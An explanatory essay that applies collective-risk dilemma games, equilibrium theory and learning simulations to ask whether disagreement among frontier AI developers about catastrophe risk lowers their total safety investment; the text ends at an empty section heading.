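# Diverging Risk Estimates Among AI Developers and Total Safety Investment: What Collective-Risk Games Predict

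## The collective-risk dilemma and the question about AI developers

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which players pay into a common fund and, if the fund misses a target, each loses their remaining money with a given probability. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to study how groups deal with a danger that threatens all their members, most often climate change. In most versions, every player faces the same probability of loss and knows what it is. By contrast, the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly given very different estimates of how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Does that disagreement lower the companies' total investment in safety? Answering this requires comparing a group whose members disagree with a group that has the same average estimate but whose members agree.

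Whether diverging risk estimates lower total safety investment depends on the circumstances. In the computer simulations in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022), giving players different levels of risk while keeping the average fixed lowered total contributions, because low-risk players cut their contributions by more than high-risk players raised theirs. But a small disagreement may change nobody's decision, and the effect of a large one depends heavily on whether the most worried players have enough money to cover what the others withhold. Safety efforts also may not add up like payments into a fund. If one careless company can cause the disaster alone, extra spending by its careful rivals does little to prevent it.

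### Public goods, free-riding and thresholds

A public good is something that people can use whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air or street lighting. People therefore have a reason to free-ride, or let others pay. *Cooperation without punishment* describes the usual laboratory version, in which each player receives the same endowment and anonymously decides how much to put into a pool. The experimenter enlarges the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. Suppose four players hold 20 euros each and the experimenter doubles the pool. A euro paid in becomes two, and the payer gets back 50 cents. Each player does best by paying nothing, but each would finish with 40 euros if everybody paid everything and only 20 if nobody paid.

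*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, stating that free-riding leads to too little investment in safety even when all parties recognise the shared benefit. Any effect of disagreement about the risk would be in addition to that shortfall.

A threshold changes the incentives to contribute. A threshold public good is provided only if total contributions reach a set amount, as with a sea wall that protects nobody until it is high enough. Contributions beyond that amount add nothing. Players still gain by free-riding if the group can reach the threshold without their money. But a player can be pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. A pivotal player who holds back a few euros loses the whole benefit, so even a selfish player may have good reason to contribute if the others have brought the group close enough.

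### The game of Milinski and colleagues

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, describes a threshold game in which a group contributes money to avoid a possible loss. Each group had six players, who started with 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. The group needed 120 euros by the end, an average of 20 euros per player, and nobody got a contribution back. If the group reached the target, the players kept their remaining money, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

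The three probabilities of loss create quite different problems. A pivotal player who pays c euros in total keeps 40 − c. If the player pays nothing and the group fails, the player expects to keep 40(1 − r), where r is the probability of loss. Paying is therefore worthwhile when c is below 40r.

| Probability of loss | Expected money per player if all pay 20 euros | Expected money per player if nobody pays | Most that a pivotal player can pay without losing by it | Groups that reached the target |
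|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 36 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 4 euros | 0 of 10 |

Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, use this limit to describe the game's equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to pay, since one player alone cannot raise 120 euros. In every other equilibrium, the players' payments add up to exactly the target and nobody pays more than 40r. At 90 per cent risk there are a great many of these, and some are very unfair, such as four players paying 30 euros each while two pay nothing. At 50 per cent the equal split is the only one of these left, and it leaves the players no better off than if nobody had paid. At 10 per cent six selfish players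 would give at most 24 euros between them, so they would not reach the target.

The results run in the direction this arithmetic predicts, but at 90 per cent risk half of the groups still missed a target that would have raised each player's expected money from 4 euros to 20. The problem there is coordination, because each player would gladly pay a fair share to complete the fund but would regret paying it if the fund failed.

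Groups succeeded more often in later repeats of the game with a 90 per cent probability of loss. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, ran the game with twelve groups without mentioning climate. More than 65 per cent of the groups succeeded, and those that failed came very close. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, by Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2017), every group succeeded. Their players contributed more than a fair share in the early rounds, whereas the 2008 groups had lagged behind until the end. Success at the same probability of loss has therefore ranged from half of the groups to all of them. A modest difference in success between two separate studies is weak evidence about the effect of risk, and comparisons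 within one experiment deserve more trust.

### Why a higher common risk does not settle the question

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, studied the game mathematically, in a large population whose members meet in random groups and tend to copy whoever earns more. Each member contributes either a fixed fraction c of their endowment or nothing. If a group of N members has fewer than M contributors, everyone in the group loses what they have left with probability r, which is the same for all. Without risk, contributors die out. With enough risk, the population can settle at a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders, in which the share of contributors rises with r.

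The mechanism is again the pivotal player. In a group of six that needs three contributors, each giving one tenth of their endowment, a member's choice decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other five contribute. When a share x of the population contributes, the chance of that is 10x²(1 − x)³. The share of contributors grows when the risk r times this chance exceeds the cost of 0.1. The chance never rises above about 0.35, so the share always falls if the risk is below roughly 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the population settles at 63 per cent contributors, provided that it starts with more than about 20 per cent. At a risk of 100 per cent, it settles at 74 per cent and needs to start with only about 12 per cent.

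In this model, contributions are zero up to a critical level of risk, where they jump and then level off. Disagreement about risk therefore need not cancel out. If contributions rose in a straight line with risk, the larger contributions of more worried developers would offset the smaller contributions of less worried ones.

A rough calculation shows that, because of the bend, disagreement can either lower or raise total contributions. Let r be the average risk estimate and δ the distance of each half of the population from it, so that δ/r measures relative diversity. Suppose that each half contributes at the same rate as a whole population sharing its estimate. If everyone puts the risk at 50 per cent, 63 per cent contribute. If half put it at 40 per cent and half at 60, a relative diversity of 0.2, 62 per cent contribute. If half put it at 25 per cent and half at 75, only 35 per cent contribute,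 because the less worried half is below the critical point. When the average estimate is 25 per cent, nobody contributes if all agree, but about 32 per cent contribute if half put the risk at zero and half at 50 per cent.

So even when the curve for common risk rises, differing estimates can lead to a rise, a fall or no change, depending on how wide the spread is and where the average lies. This calculation also omits the way people with different estimates respond to one another within the same group. The worried may contribute more because the others will not, or may give up because the target now looks hopeless. Santos and Pacheco did not model such groups. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), theorists still mostly treat the level of risk as a fixed parameter that players perceive with certainty, which leaves no room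 for differing estimates.

### What differs between players, and what counts as failure

Players can differ in risk perception, the probability they assign to the disaster if the group misses the target. They can also differ in risk exposure, the probability or size of the loss they actually face. Suppose two players in the 40-euro game, Anna and Ben, both face a 50 per cent probability of loss, but Anna thinks it is 90 per cent and Ben thinks it is 10. Anna pays 20 euros, Ben pays nothing, and the group misses the target. Anna can then expect to keep 10 euros and Ben 20. If Anna really faced a 90 per cent probability and Ben 10, and they made the same choices, Anna could expect to keep 2 euros and Ben 36.

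Merhej and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that it affects what happens to players afterwards but not how they behave. This is right for players who act on a fixed risk estimate, but less certain for players who learn from repeated losses, because those losses would contradict Ben's optimism only if it were mistaken. Players cannot learn this way from a disaster that can happen only once. The distinction also matters for the remedy, because better evidence can bring perceptions together but cannot equalise exposures. Players with unequal exposure may still want different things even when they agree on every fact.

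Total contributions, the sum of what all players pay, also differ from target achievement, the share of groups whose total reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 120 euros, two groups that collect 118 euros each pay 236 euros in total and avert no disaster, while two groups that collect 120 and 60 pay 180 and avert one. Near misses are common in the laboratory, and they are the worst result for the players, who have spent their money without reducing the danger. Disagreement could therefore lower total contributions without changing the number of disasters, or the reverse.

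### The frontier developers as players

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also train their own models. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

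How many of these belong on the list depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.) User votes rank the developers differently. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November reported by IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places, Meta was fourth, Anthropic's newest entry was seventh, and the highest-ranked Chinese model was 22nd, though such votes record what users like more than what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies, including the French developer Mistral. Whether the game has three players or nine matters because Santos and Pacheco, and also Hilbe and colleagues, found that larger groups have more trouble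 reaching a target.

In the game, a developer's endowment is its money, staff, computing power and time. Its safety contribution is the part it gives up to reduce a shared danger, either by paying for research and testing or by delaying a model. The threshold is the amount of safety effort that would prevent a catastrophe. The disaster is an event that destroys the value of what every developer has kept, whatever other harm it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model AI companies in a similar way. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and the disaster would end the profits of both. The contribution is delay, since a firm that slows down forgoes profit and may lose ground to its rival.

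The comparison between the game and AI development is doubtful at several points. Nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether there is one, since danger may fall gradually as effort rises. The safety efforts of separate companies may not sum the way contributions to the fund do. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and so pays for itself, unlike money put into the fund. Some accidents would ruin one company while sparing its competitors. Most of those who would suffer in a catastrophe are not developers, and the game does not include them as players.

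## What equilibrium theory predicts when risk estimates differ

An equilibrium analysis includes how players with different estimates respond to one another, which the rough calculation based on Santos and Pacheco's model left out. In its simplest form, it assumes that players care only about their own expected money, and that they know each other's estimates but still disagree.

### The most that a player will pay

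In the 40-euro game, a pivotal player will pay at most the probability of loss times the endowment. When estimates differ, each player uses their own, so a player i who puts the risk at rᵢ will pay at most 40rᵢ euros. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, derive the equivalent limit for players who face different losses: the endowment times the probability of disaster times the share of the money it destroys. A player with a two-thirds chance of losing 60 per cent has the same limit, 16 euros, as one with a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Differences in perceived risk therefore affect the limit in the same way as differences in exposure.

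The six limits add up to 40(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆), which is 240 times the average estimate, so the spread of the estimates doesn't affect the total. If three players raise their estimates by δ and the other three lower theirs by δ, the group is willing to pay the same total as before.

This depends on equal endowments. Suppose three players put the risk at 0.9 and three at 0.3, and they hold 240 euros between them. With 40 euros each, they will pay up to 144 in total. If the worried players hold 60 each and the sceptics 20, that total rises to 180. If the sceptics hold 60 each and the worried players 20, it falls to 108, which is too little to meet a target of 120. A correlation between wealth and worry can therefore affect whether the group meets its target, even when disagreement alone does not.

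Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium however willing the players are to contribute, and in every other equilibrium the contributions add up to exactly the target. Disagreement about the risk can therefore change the equilibrium total only by changing whether the group reaches the target. Groups in laboratory experiments often fall just short of the target, but those outcomes are not equilibria.

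### Three cases with the same relative diversity

In each of the following cases, six players each hold 40 euros, and the disagreement is half the average estimate (δ/r = 0.5). The cases differ in the target and in whether players can choose how much they pay.

| Payments allowed | Target | Risk estimates | Most that each will pay | Combined willingness | Highest equilibrium total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
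| Any amount | 120 | All 0.6 | 24 | 144 | 120 |
| Any amount | 120 | Three at 0.9, three at 0.3 | 36 or 12 | 144 | 120 |
| 20 or nothing | 80 | All 0.6 | 24 | 144 | 80 |
| 20 or nothing | 80 | Three at 0.9, three at 0.3 | 36 or 12 | 144 | 0 |
| 20 or nothing | 60 | All 0.4 | 16 | 96 | 0 |
| 20 or nothing | 60 | Three at 0.6, three at 0.2 | 24 or 8 | 96 | 60 |

When players can choose how much to pay and the target is 120 euros, both groups can reach it, but they cannot divide the payments in the same way. If everyone puts the risk at 0.6, each can pay 20 euros and keep 20, which beats the 16 they would expect to keep after a failure. In the mixed group, a player who puts the risk at 0.3 expects to keep 28 euros if the fund fails, and so will pay at most 12. The three worried players must then pay an average of at least 28 each. For example, everyone could pay in proportion to their risk estimate,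 with each worried player paying 30 euros and each sceptic 10. Each worried player would then keep 10 euros, compared with an expected 4 after a failure, and each sceptic would keep 30, compared with 28.

So the outcome depends on how the group shares the burden. If the group insists on equal shares, the least worried member can block the target, and the group can reach it only if the lowest estimate is at least 0.5. If the average estimate is 0.6, individual estimates can then differ from it by up to 0.1 without any effect. A slightly larger disagreement reduces the equilibrium total from 120 to zero. The worried players may also resent paying three times as much as the sceptics, though a model of players who care only about their own money leaves that out.

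The divided group does worse when each player can pay only 20 euros or nothing and the target is 80 euros, so four players must pay. Any player whose risk estimate is at least 0.5 is willing to pay if that payment decides whether the group reaches the target. A group that agrees on 0.6 therefore has six willing members, while the divided group has only three. Those three would pay more than 20 euros each if the rules allowed it, but together they can raise only 60. Because they know this would fall short of the target, they pay nothing either.

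Under the same all-or-nothing rule, disagreement can help a group reach a target of 60, which requires three players to pay. If everyone puts the risk at 0.4, nobody will pay. If three players instead put it at 0.6 and the others at 0.2, the first three can pay 20 each and complete the fund. The disagreement also determines who pays, since only those three are willing. In the group that agreed on 0.6 and needed four contributors, there were 15 possible sets of four, and each player would have preferred to be left out.

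Differences in risk estimates can lower, preserve or raise total contributions. When payments come in fixed amounts, the total depends on how many players have estimates above the level that makes paying worthwhile. If the average estimate is above that level, disagreement can only push players below it, whereas if the average is below, disagreement can lift some players above it. Money and computing power for safety research can be contributed in almost any amount, so they don't fit this fixed-payment case well. Withholding a model from release fits it better because that decision is closer to all-or-nothing.

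### Caution and payment in stages

These results assume that players are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. Waichman and colleagues also state the condition for players who dislike gambles, and for these players the spread in risk estimates does change the total that the group will pay. If a player's satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, the most that they will pay becomes 40(1 − (1 − rᵢ)²). Six players at 0.6 would then pay up to 202 euros between them, and a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.3 would pay up to 180. The higher estimates add less than the lower ones remove, because a player who already expects disaster will already pay nearly the maximum. But disliking gambles also raises the sceptic's limit from 12 euros to just over 20. The equal split that risk-neutral sceptics refused becomes barely acceptable, so a group that insists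 on equal shares does better than it would with risk-neutral players.

Paying in several rounds can also change the most a player will pay. Money already paid is gone whatever happens, so a player who has paid s euros will add up to rᵢ(40 − s) to save the rest. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues point out in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011) that the value of success shrinks as players contribute, since they have less left to lose. Even so, a player may pay more in total than they would have agreed to at the start. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.3 would refuse to pay 20 euros at the start, but after paying 12 in the early rounds would give up to 8.40 more to protect the remaining 28. A sceptic who foresaw this would avoid paying the first 12. Waichman and colleagues set the problem aside by treating a player's ten payments as one plan made at the start.

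### When more effort gradually lowers the danger

Without a threshold, no player is pivotal in the same sense, because every euro reduces the danger a little. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses such a case for people who jointly maintain a computer system. The chance that the system works depends on the sum of their efforts, and each person bears the cost of their own. If payoffs are linear in money, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the total and everyone else free-rides. (If the system is only as reliable as its least careful maintainer, the person with the lowest ratio determines the outcome.)

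The same reasoning applies to risk estimates, because a more worried player expects a larger benefit from each euro. Suppose that six players each stand to lose 10,000 euros and that the probability of the disaster is p·exp(−C/100), where p is the starting risk and C the total paid. One more euro then reduces a player's expected loss by about 100p·exp(−C/100). A player keeps paying until this falls to one euro, which happens when

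C = 100 ln(100p).

If all six players estimate the starting risk at 0.10, they pay a total of 230 euros. If three estimate it at 0.18 and three at 0.02, the worried players want a total of 289 euros and the sceptics want only 69. The worried players pay the full 289, and the sceptics have no reason to add anything because the total is already far above what they want.

Here a wider spread of estimates raises total spending because the total depends on the highest estimate rather than the average. If the true starting risk is 10 per cent, the group that agrees reduces it to 1 per cent and the divided group to about 0.56 per cent. Both groups spend less than would be best for their members collectively. A planner who counted the expected losses of all six players would spend 409 euros in either case, because the combined expected loss depends only on the average estimate. Disagreement brings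 spending closer to that figure, at the expense of the most worried members.

The 289 euros have to come from three people, however. The following totals apply if no player can spend more than a certain amount.

| Limit on each player's spending | Total if all put the risk at 0.10 | Total if three say 0.18 and three say 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 60 | 60 |
| 20 euros | 120 | 69 |
| 40 euros | 230 | 120 |
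| 80 euros | 230 | 240 |
| 100 euros | 230 | 289 |

With a limit of 40 euros each, the worried players spend everything they have and reach 120. The sceptics could add another 120 but see no need to, so disagreement nearly halves the total. Disagreement stops lowering the total once the worried players have about 77 euros each, and it has its full benefit once they have about 96. With a limit of 10 euros, even the sceptics think the group is spending too little, so everyone pays the maximum and the difference in their estimates has no effect. A worried developer with a small budget among rich sceptics would be in the same position as the worried players with 40 euros.

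### Who holds the money

In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied a more general model in which people may value each euro more as they have fewer left. Under weak assumptions, this model has a single equilibrium, unlike the threshold game. A small transfer of wealth among contributors leaves total contributions unchanged, because a person who receives an extra euro contributes one euro more to the public good and the person who lost it contributes one euro less.

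Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this neutrality result and its limits. The result holds only if the transfer is among contributors and all of them keep contributing. Total contributions depend on the contributors' combined income, so if a disagreement about risk leads half the group to stop contributing, their income no longer affects the total.

Moving money from non-contributors to contributors can raise the total, and Faias and colleagues describe conditions under which everyone gains from it. The group with a limit of 40 euros meets those conditions. If each sceptic gave 20 euros to a worried player, the worried players would have 60 euros each and would spend it all, raising the total from 120 to 180 euros. Each sceptic would value the extra protection at about 27 euros, more than the 20 it cost. But a sceptic who gave 20 euros alone would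 get only about 11 euros' worth of protection. Everyone can therefore gain without changing their minds about the risk, but only if the sceptics act together.

Even if redistributing wealth leaves total investment unchanged, differences in risk estimates can still change it. Suppose that each of the six players has 100 euros, and that the burden of giving up the next euro is 100/(100 − c) after a player has paid c, so it doubles once half the money is gone. A group that agrees on a risk estimate of 0.10 pays about 192 euros. A mild disagreement, with estimates of 0.12 and 0.08, lowers the total to about 188. With estimates of 0.18 and 0.02, the total is about 189, and the three worried players pay all of it, at 63 each. The large gain from disagreement disappears because the worried players stop well before the total they would have wanted if money had kept the same value to them.

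According to Faias and colleagues, the neutrality result is a special case of a 1985 theorem by Bergstrom and Varian on when an equilibrium does not depend on how characteristics are distributed among the players. Risk estimates meet the theorem's condition in the threshold game with free choice of payment, where each player's limit rises linearly with their estimate, but not in either version of the gradual game.

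The total also depends on the order in which players act. Varian shows that when two people move one after the other, the total is never higher than when they move at the same time, and it can be lower. Suppose two players have no limit on spending, and one puts the starting risk at 0.15 while the other puts it at 0.05. If they decide simultaneously, the worried player pays 271 euros and the sceptic pays nothing. If the worried player can first commit to paying nothing, the sceptic will pay 161. The worried player then expects to lose 300 euros to the remaining danger, which is better than paying 271 and still expecting to lose 100. Two players who agreed on 0.10 would have paid 230 in total in either order. Disagreement therefore raises the total when the players decide simultaneously and lowers it when the worried player commits first. Committing first helps the worried player only if the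 commitment is believable and the disagreement is moderate. With estimates of 0.18 and 0.02, the sceptic would pay so little that the worried player would rather pay 289.

### How steeply the risk falls

Real dangers may lie between a sharp threshold and a smooth decline. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, worked out what happens for any curve along which risk falls as contributions rise. Their players are identical, each makes a single payment, and the disaster takes whatever they have left. Let x be the share of the endowment that every player pays, q the resulting chance of keeping the rest, and d the number of players. In an equilibrium with positive contributions,

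(1 − x) × slope of q = d × q.

In a group of d players, a player who contributes a little more bears the full cost but raises the group's average contribution by only 1/d of the extra amount. The larger the group, the more sharply risk must fall as the average rises for the extra contribution to be worthwhile. A threshold makes this drop as sharp as possible, so the original game can sustain large contributions in a group of any finite size if the risk is high enough.

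If the risk of disaster falls in a straight line, from certainty when nobody contributes to zero when everyone contributes everything, each of d players contributes 1/(d + 1) of their endowment in equilibrium. Two players give a third each. Six players with 40 euros each give 5.70, although the group would do best if each gave 20. Hagel and colleagues also tried an S-shaped curve, on which the risk falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Doubling its steepness raised the equilibrium contribution in a group of five from about 44 to 63 per cent of the endowment.

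All the players in these calculations saw the same curve, but the equations also work for players who disagree. Suppose that six players with 40 euros each believe that the risk falls in a straight line to zero, and differ only about where it starts. A player whose estimate of the starting risk is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent, pays nothing. If all six estimate 90 per cent, they contribute about 11 euros in total. If three estimate 100 per cent and three estimate 80, the average is still 90, but the three with the higher estimate contribute 30 euros between them. At an average of 60 per cent, nobody pays if all six agree, but the group contributes 10 euros if three estimate 90 per cent and three estimate 30.

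Disagreement helps in both examples, but much less than a threshold would. Players with an average estimate of 60 per cent could raise 120 euros to reach a known target, whether they agreed or not. When risk falls in a straight line as contributions rise, they raise at most 10 euros in these examples. How the risk responds to contributions therefore matters more than how much people disagree about its size. People can also disagree about that response. A developer may accept a high estimate of the risk and still contribute little because it believes its own efforts would hardly change the outcome.

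Hagel and colleagues found that attitudes to risk also have uneven effects. Players who dislike risk may contribute far more than risk-neutral players, while those who enjoy it behave much like risk-neutral players, who already contribute little when the risk curve is gradual. Two developers with the same risk estimate could therefore behave differently. The calculations again cover only groups in which everyone has the same attitude, so they do not show how a mixed group would behave.

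### When players do not know each other's estimates

Developers can hear what their rivals say about the danger without knowing what those rivals believe or how they would act on it. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1988) models a threshold public good as a Bayesian game, in which players know their own preferences but only the likely range of other people's. In that model, each player privately knows how much they care about others. A private estimate of the risk has a similar effect, since it also determines how much a player expects to gain from the group's success.

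In the equilibria of such games, each player follows a cut-off, contributing if their estimate is above a certain level and otherwise paying nothing. The cut-off depends on how likely the player is to be pivotal. Consider three players with 40 euros each, two of whom must pay 20 to prevent the loss. A payment is decisive if exactly one of the other two pays. It is wasted if neither does, and unnecessary if both do. If each of the others pays with probability x, the cut-off is

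1/(1 + 2x − 3x²).

A player who doesn't know how many others will contribute needs a risk estimate of at least 0.75 before contributing. If the player knew that exactly one of the others would contribute, any estimate above 0.5 would be enough.

Suppose that each player's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.6. In equilibrium, players contribute only if their estimate is above about 0.75. Each player therefore contributes with a probability of 31 per cent, and the group succeeds 23 per cent of the time. Yet 68 per cent of such groups contain at least two players with estimates above 0.5, who would contribute if each were sure the other would. Most failures happen because players don't know each other's estimates.

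Agreeing on the risk would not always solve the problem. If all three players are known to put the risk at 0.6, any two can complete the fund, but the players must first settle which two will pay. If they cannot, and all follow the same rule, nobody pays, because 0.6 is below 0.75. The group with widely scattered private estimates does better than that, because it sometimes contains two players worried enough to pay without any assurance.

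Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, tested this kind of model in a laboratory game in which two of three players had to contribute for all three to benefit. The players' endowments were private. When players decided simultaneously and without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium model.

Refunds change the effect of private disagreement. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) studies a fund that returns all payments if they fall short of a target the players do not know. If one player's private value for the public good becomes more variable around the same average, that player gives more on average and the others give less, but the expected total rises. When every target up to some maximum is equally likely, a player's best payment is half the amount by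 which their own value exceeds what they expect the others to pay, or nothing if it does not exceed it.

The expected total rises because payments cannot fall below zero. Suppose that two players each value success at 12 euros. Each pays 4, for a total of 8. If the first player's value is instead equally likely to be 24 or 0, that player pays about 10.30 at the high value and nothing at the low one, an average of about 5.10. The other player cuts back to 3.40, and the expected total rises to about 8.60. The increase is small, and it depends on players getting a refund if the group falls short. Safety spending offers no such refund, because a developer cannot recover the months it gave up if its rivals do too little.

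Communication could reveal who is willing to contribute, but players have a reason to understate their worry and let others contribute instead. Simple messages had mixed results in Palfrey and Rosenthal's 1991 experiment. In *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Public Goods Games*, Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2015) gave players private costs and compared yes-or-no messages, a larger set of numerical messages, and free text chat. Only chat produced significant gains, and groups that used it did as well as theory allowed.

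Players could also learn about each other over time, since those who contribute early show that they are serious. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models people with private costs who decide each period whether to join an effort that needs a minimum number of participants, and who cannot withdraw once they join. Those with the lowest costs join first, while the rest wait, hoping that enough others will join that they won't have to. If one volunteer is enough, someone eventually joins as long as the benefit exceeds at least one person's cost, and the only loss is delay.

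If the effort needs several volunteers, it may stop for good. Each period in which too few people join makes those who remain more pessimistic about the others' costs. They cannot tell whether the others are waiting their turn or will never join, and at some point nobody is willing to join next. This can happen even when the group contains more than enough people whose benefit exceeds their cost. If developers differ in their risk estimates rather than their costs, a few worried developers could make sacrifices early and then stop, while others who were worried enough to join held back because they mistook the general inaction for scepticism about the risk.

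## Simulations of learners who perceive different risks

Equilibrium theory assumes that players work out their best choice, but people and companies may instead repeat what has worked for them and drop what has not. Ramona Merhej and colleagues simulated players who learn this way. Their three papers are the main source of the claim that differing risk estimates lower total contributions.

The first study, by Merhej and colleagues (the "workshop paper" below), varied the risk exposure of the simulated players, or agents. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022; the "incentives paper") also varied risk exposure and added payments between agents. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022; the "perception paper") varied risk perception,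 with half the agents underestimating a common risk and half overestimating it.

### The game and the learning rule

All three papers simulate a population of 200 agents, each with one unit of wealth. Each game is played by six agents drawn at random, who each contribute either 10 per cent of their wealth or nothing. The group reaches the target if at least three contribute. If it falls short, a disaster may take 70 per cent of what an agent has left. The probability of this is r + δ for half the agents and r − δ for the other half, so the average stays at r.

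An agent's payoff is the logarithm of the share of its wealth it keeps. Contributing lowers the payoff by 0.105, and a disaster lowers it by 1.204. A group in which everyone contributes therefore does better than a group in which nobody contributes only if the risk of disaster is above 0.105/1.204, or about 9 per cent.

The agents know none of these numbers. They see only what they did and what it cost them, and they learn by a rule that the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev devised to describe how people behave in experiments. Each agent carries two scores, called propensities, one for contributing (q₁) and one for holding back (q₂). It contributes with probability

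exp(q₁) / (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂)).

After each game, the agent shrinks both scores by 0.1 per cent, so that older payoffs gradually count for less, and adds the new payoff to the score of the action it took. Payoffs are never positive, so they can make an agent less likely to repeat an action but never more likely. An agent that starts with equal scores changes as follows after one game.

| What the agent did | What happened | Payoff | New probability of contributing |
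|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | No disaster | −0.105 | 47% |
| Contributed | Disaster | −1.309 | 21% |
| Held back | No disaster | 0 | 50% |
| Held back | Disaster | −1.204 | 77% |

An agent becomes more willing to contribute only when it holds back and a disaster follows. The researchers have every agent play at least 30,000 games before they measure what it has learned, and they repeat each simulation five times.

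### What the agents learned

A small disagreement about risk had almost no effect except when the average risk was low. In the perception paper, Merhej and colleagues set δ at 0.1 and found no significant difference in contributions, target achievement or remaining wealth at any average risk of 0.3 or more. At an average risk of 0.1, total contributions and target achievement both fell. The half of the learners that perceived a higher risk contributed about 45 per cent of the time, and the other half contributed 3 per cent of the time.

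The largest effect appeared when both r and δ were 0.5, so half the agents were certain to suffer the disaster if their group missed the target and the other half were safe. Merhej and colleagues report in the incentives paper that the agents at high risk then contributed 58 per cent of the time and those at low risk almost never. The average was therefore about 29 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when everyone faced a risk of 0.5. The share of groups reaching the target fell from 80 per cent to 27 per cent.

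Contributions roughly halved, while success fell by two-thirds. The threshold accounts for the difference. If each agent contributes with probability x, the chance that a group of six has at least three contributors is

1 − (1 − x)⁶ − 6x(1 − x)⁵ − 15x²(1 − x)⁴.

This gives 82 per cent when x is 0.6 and 24 per cent when x is 0.29, close to the simulated figures. Losing a contributor matters less near the top of the range, because a group can lose one or two and still have the three it needs to meet the threshold.

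In both cases with a large effect, δ equals r, so the less worried half perceives no risk. This is the greatest relative diversity the model allows, and the results look quite different at lower values.

### Why the worried half does not make up the difference

At lower values of δ, the worried half raises its contributions too little, and in the extreme case it does not raise them at all. Agents certain to suffer the disaster contributed 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than agents did when they all faced a risk of one half.

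The learning rule explains this. An agent's two scores stay close together only if its accumulated losses from each action are about equal, because otherwise it would nearly stop taking the more painful one. In the long run, therefore,

(rate of contributing) / (rate of holding back) ≈ (average loss after holding back) / (average loss after contributing).

An agent at no risk loses nothing by holding back, so its contribution rate drops almost to zero. An agent at 100 per cent risk loses about 1.00 on average after holding back and 0.73 after contributing, since most of its groups fail whatever it does. The ratio of those losses, 1.37, corresponds to contributing 58 per cent of the time. When r and δ are both 0.1, the same formula gives 45 and 3 per cent for the two halves, again matching the simulations.

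Under this rule, contributions can fall to almost nothing but cannot rise much above 60 per cent, however high the agent perceives the risk to be. When a group keeps failing, contributing and holding back both end in disaster, so the agent learns to avoid both about equally. The formula also approximates the results for intermediate values, here at an average risk of 0.5.

| δ | Relative diversity (δ/r) | More worried half contributes | Less worried half contributes | Average | Groups that reach the target |
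|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 59% | 53% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 61% | 49% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 63% | 43% | 53% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 63% | 33% | 48% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% | 3% | 31% | 27% |

The figures without disagreement are three points below the simulated 60 and 80 per cent, but the overall shape matches the published curves, which drop most steeply at the last step. When half the agents put the risk at 20 per cent and half at 80, average contributions fall by only about four points. Most of the fall comes when the less worried half lowers its estimate from 10 per cent to zero. For AI developers, it therefore matters whether the least worried companies consider the risk low or treat it as zero.

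### Exposure, perception and who bears the loss

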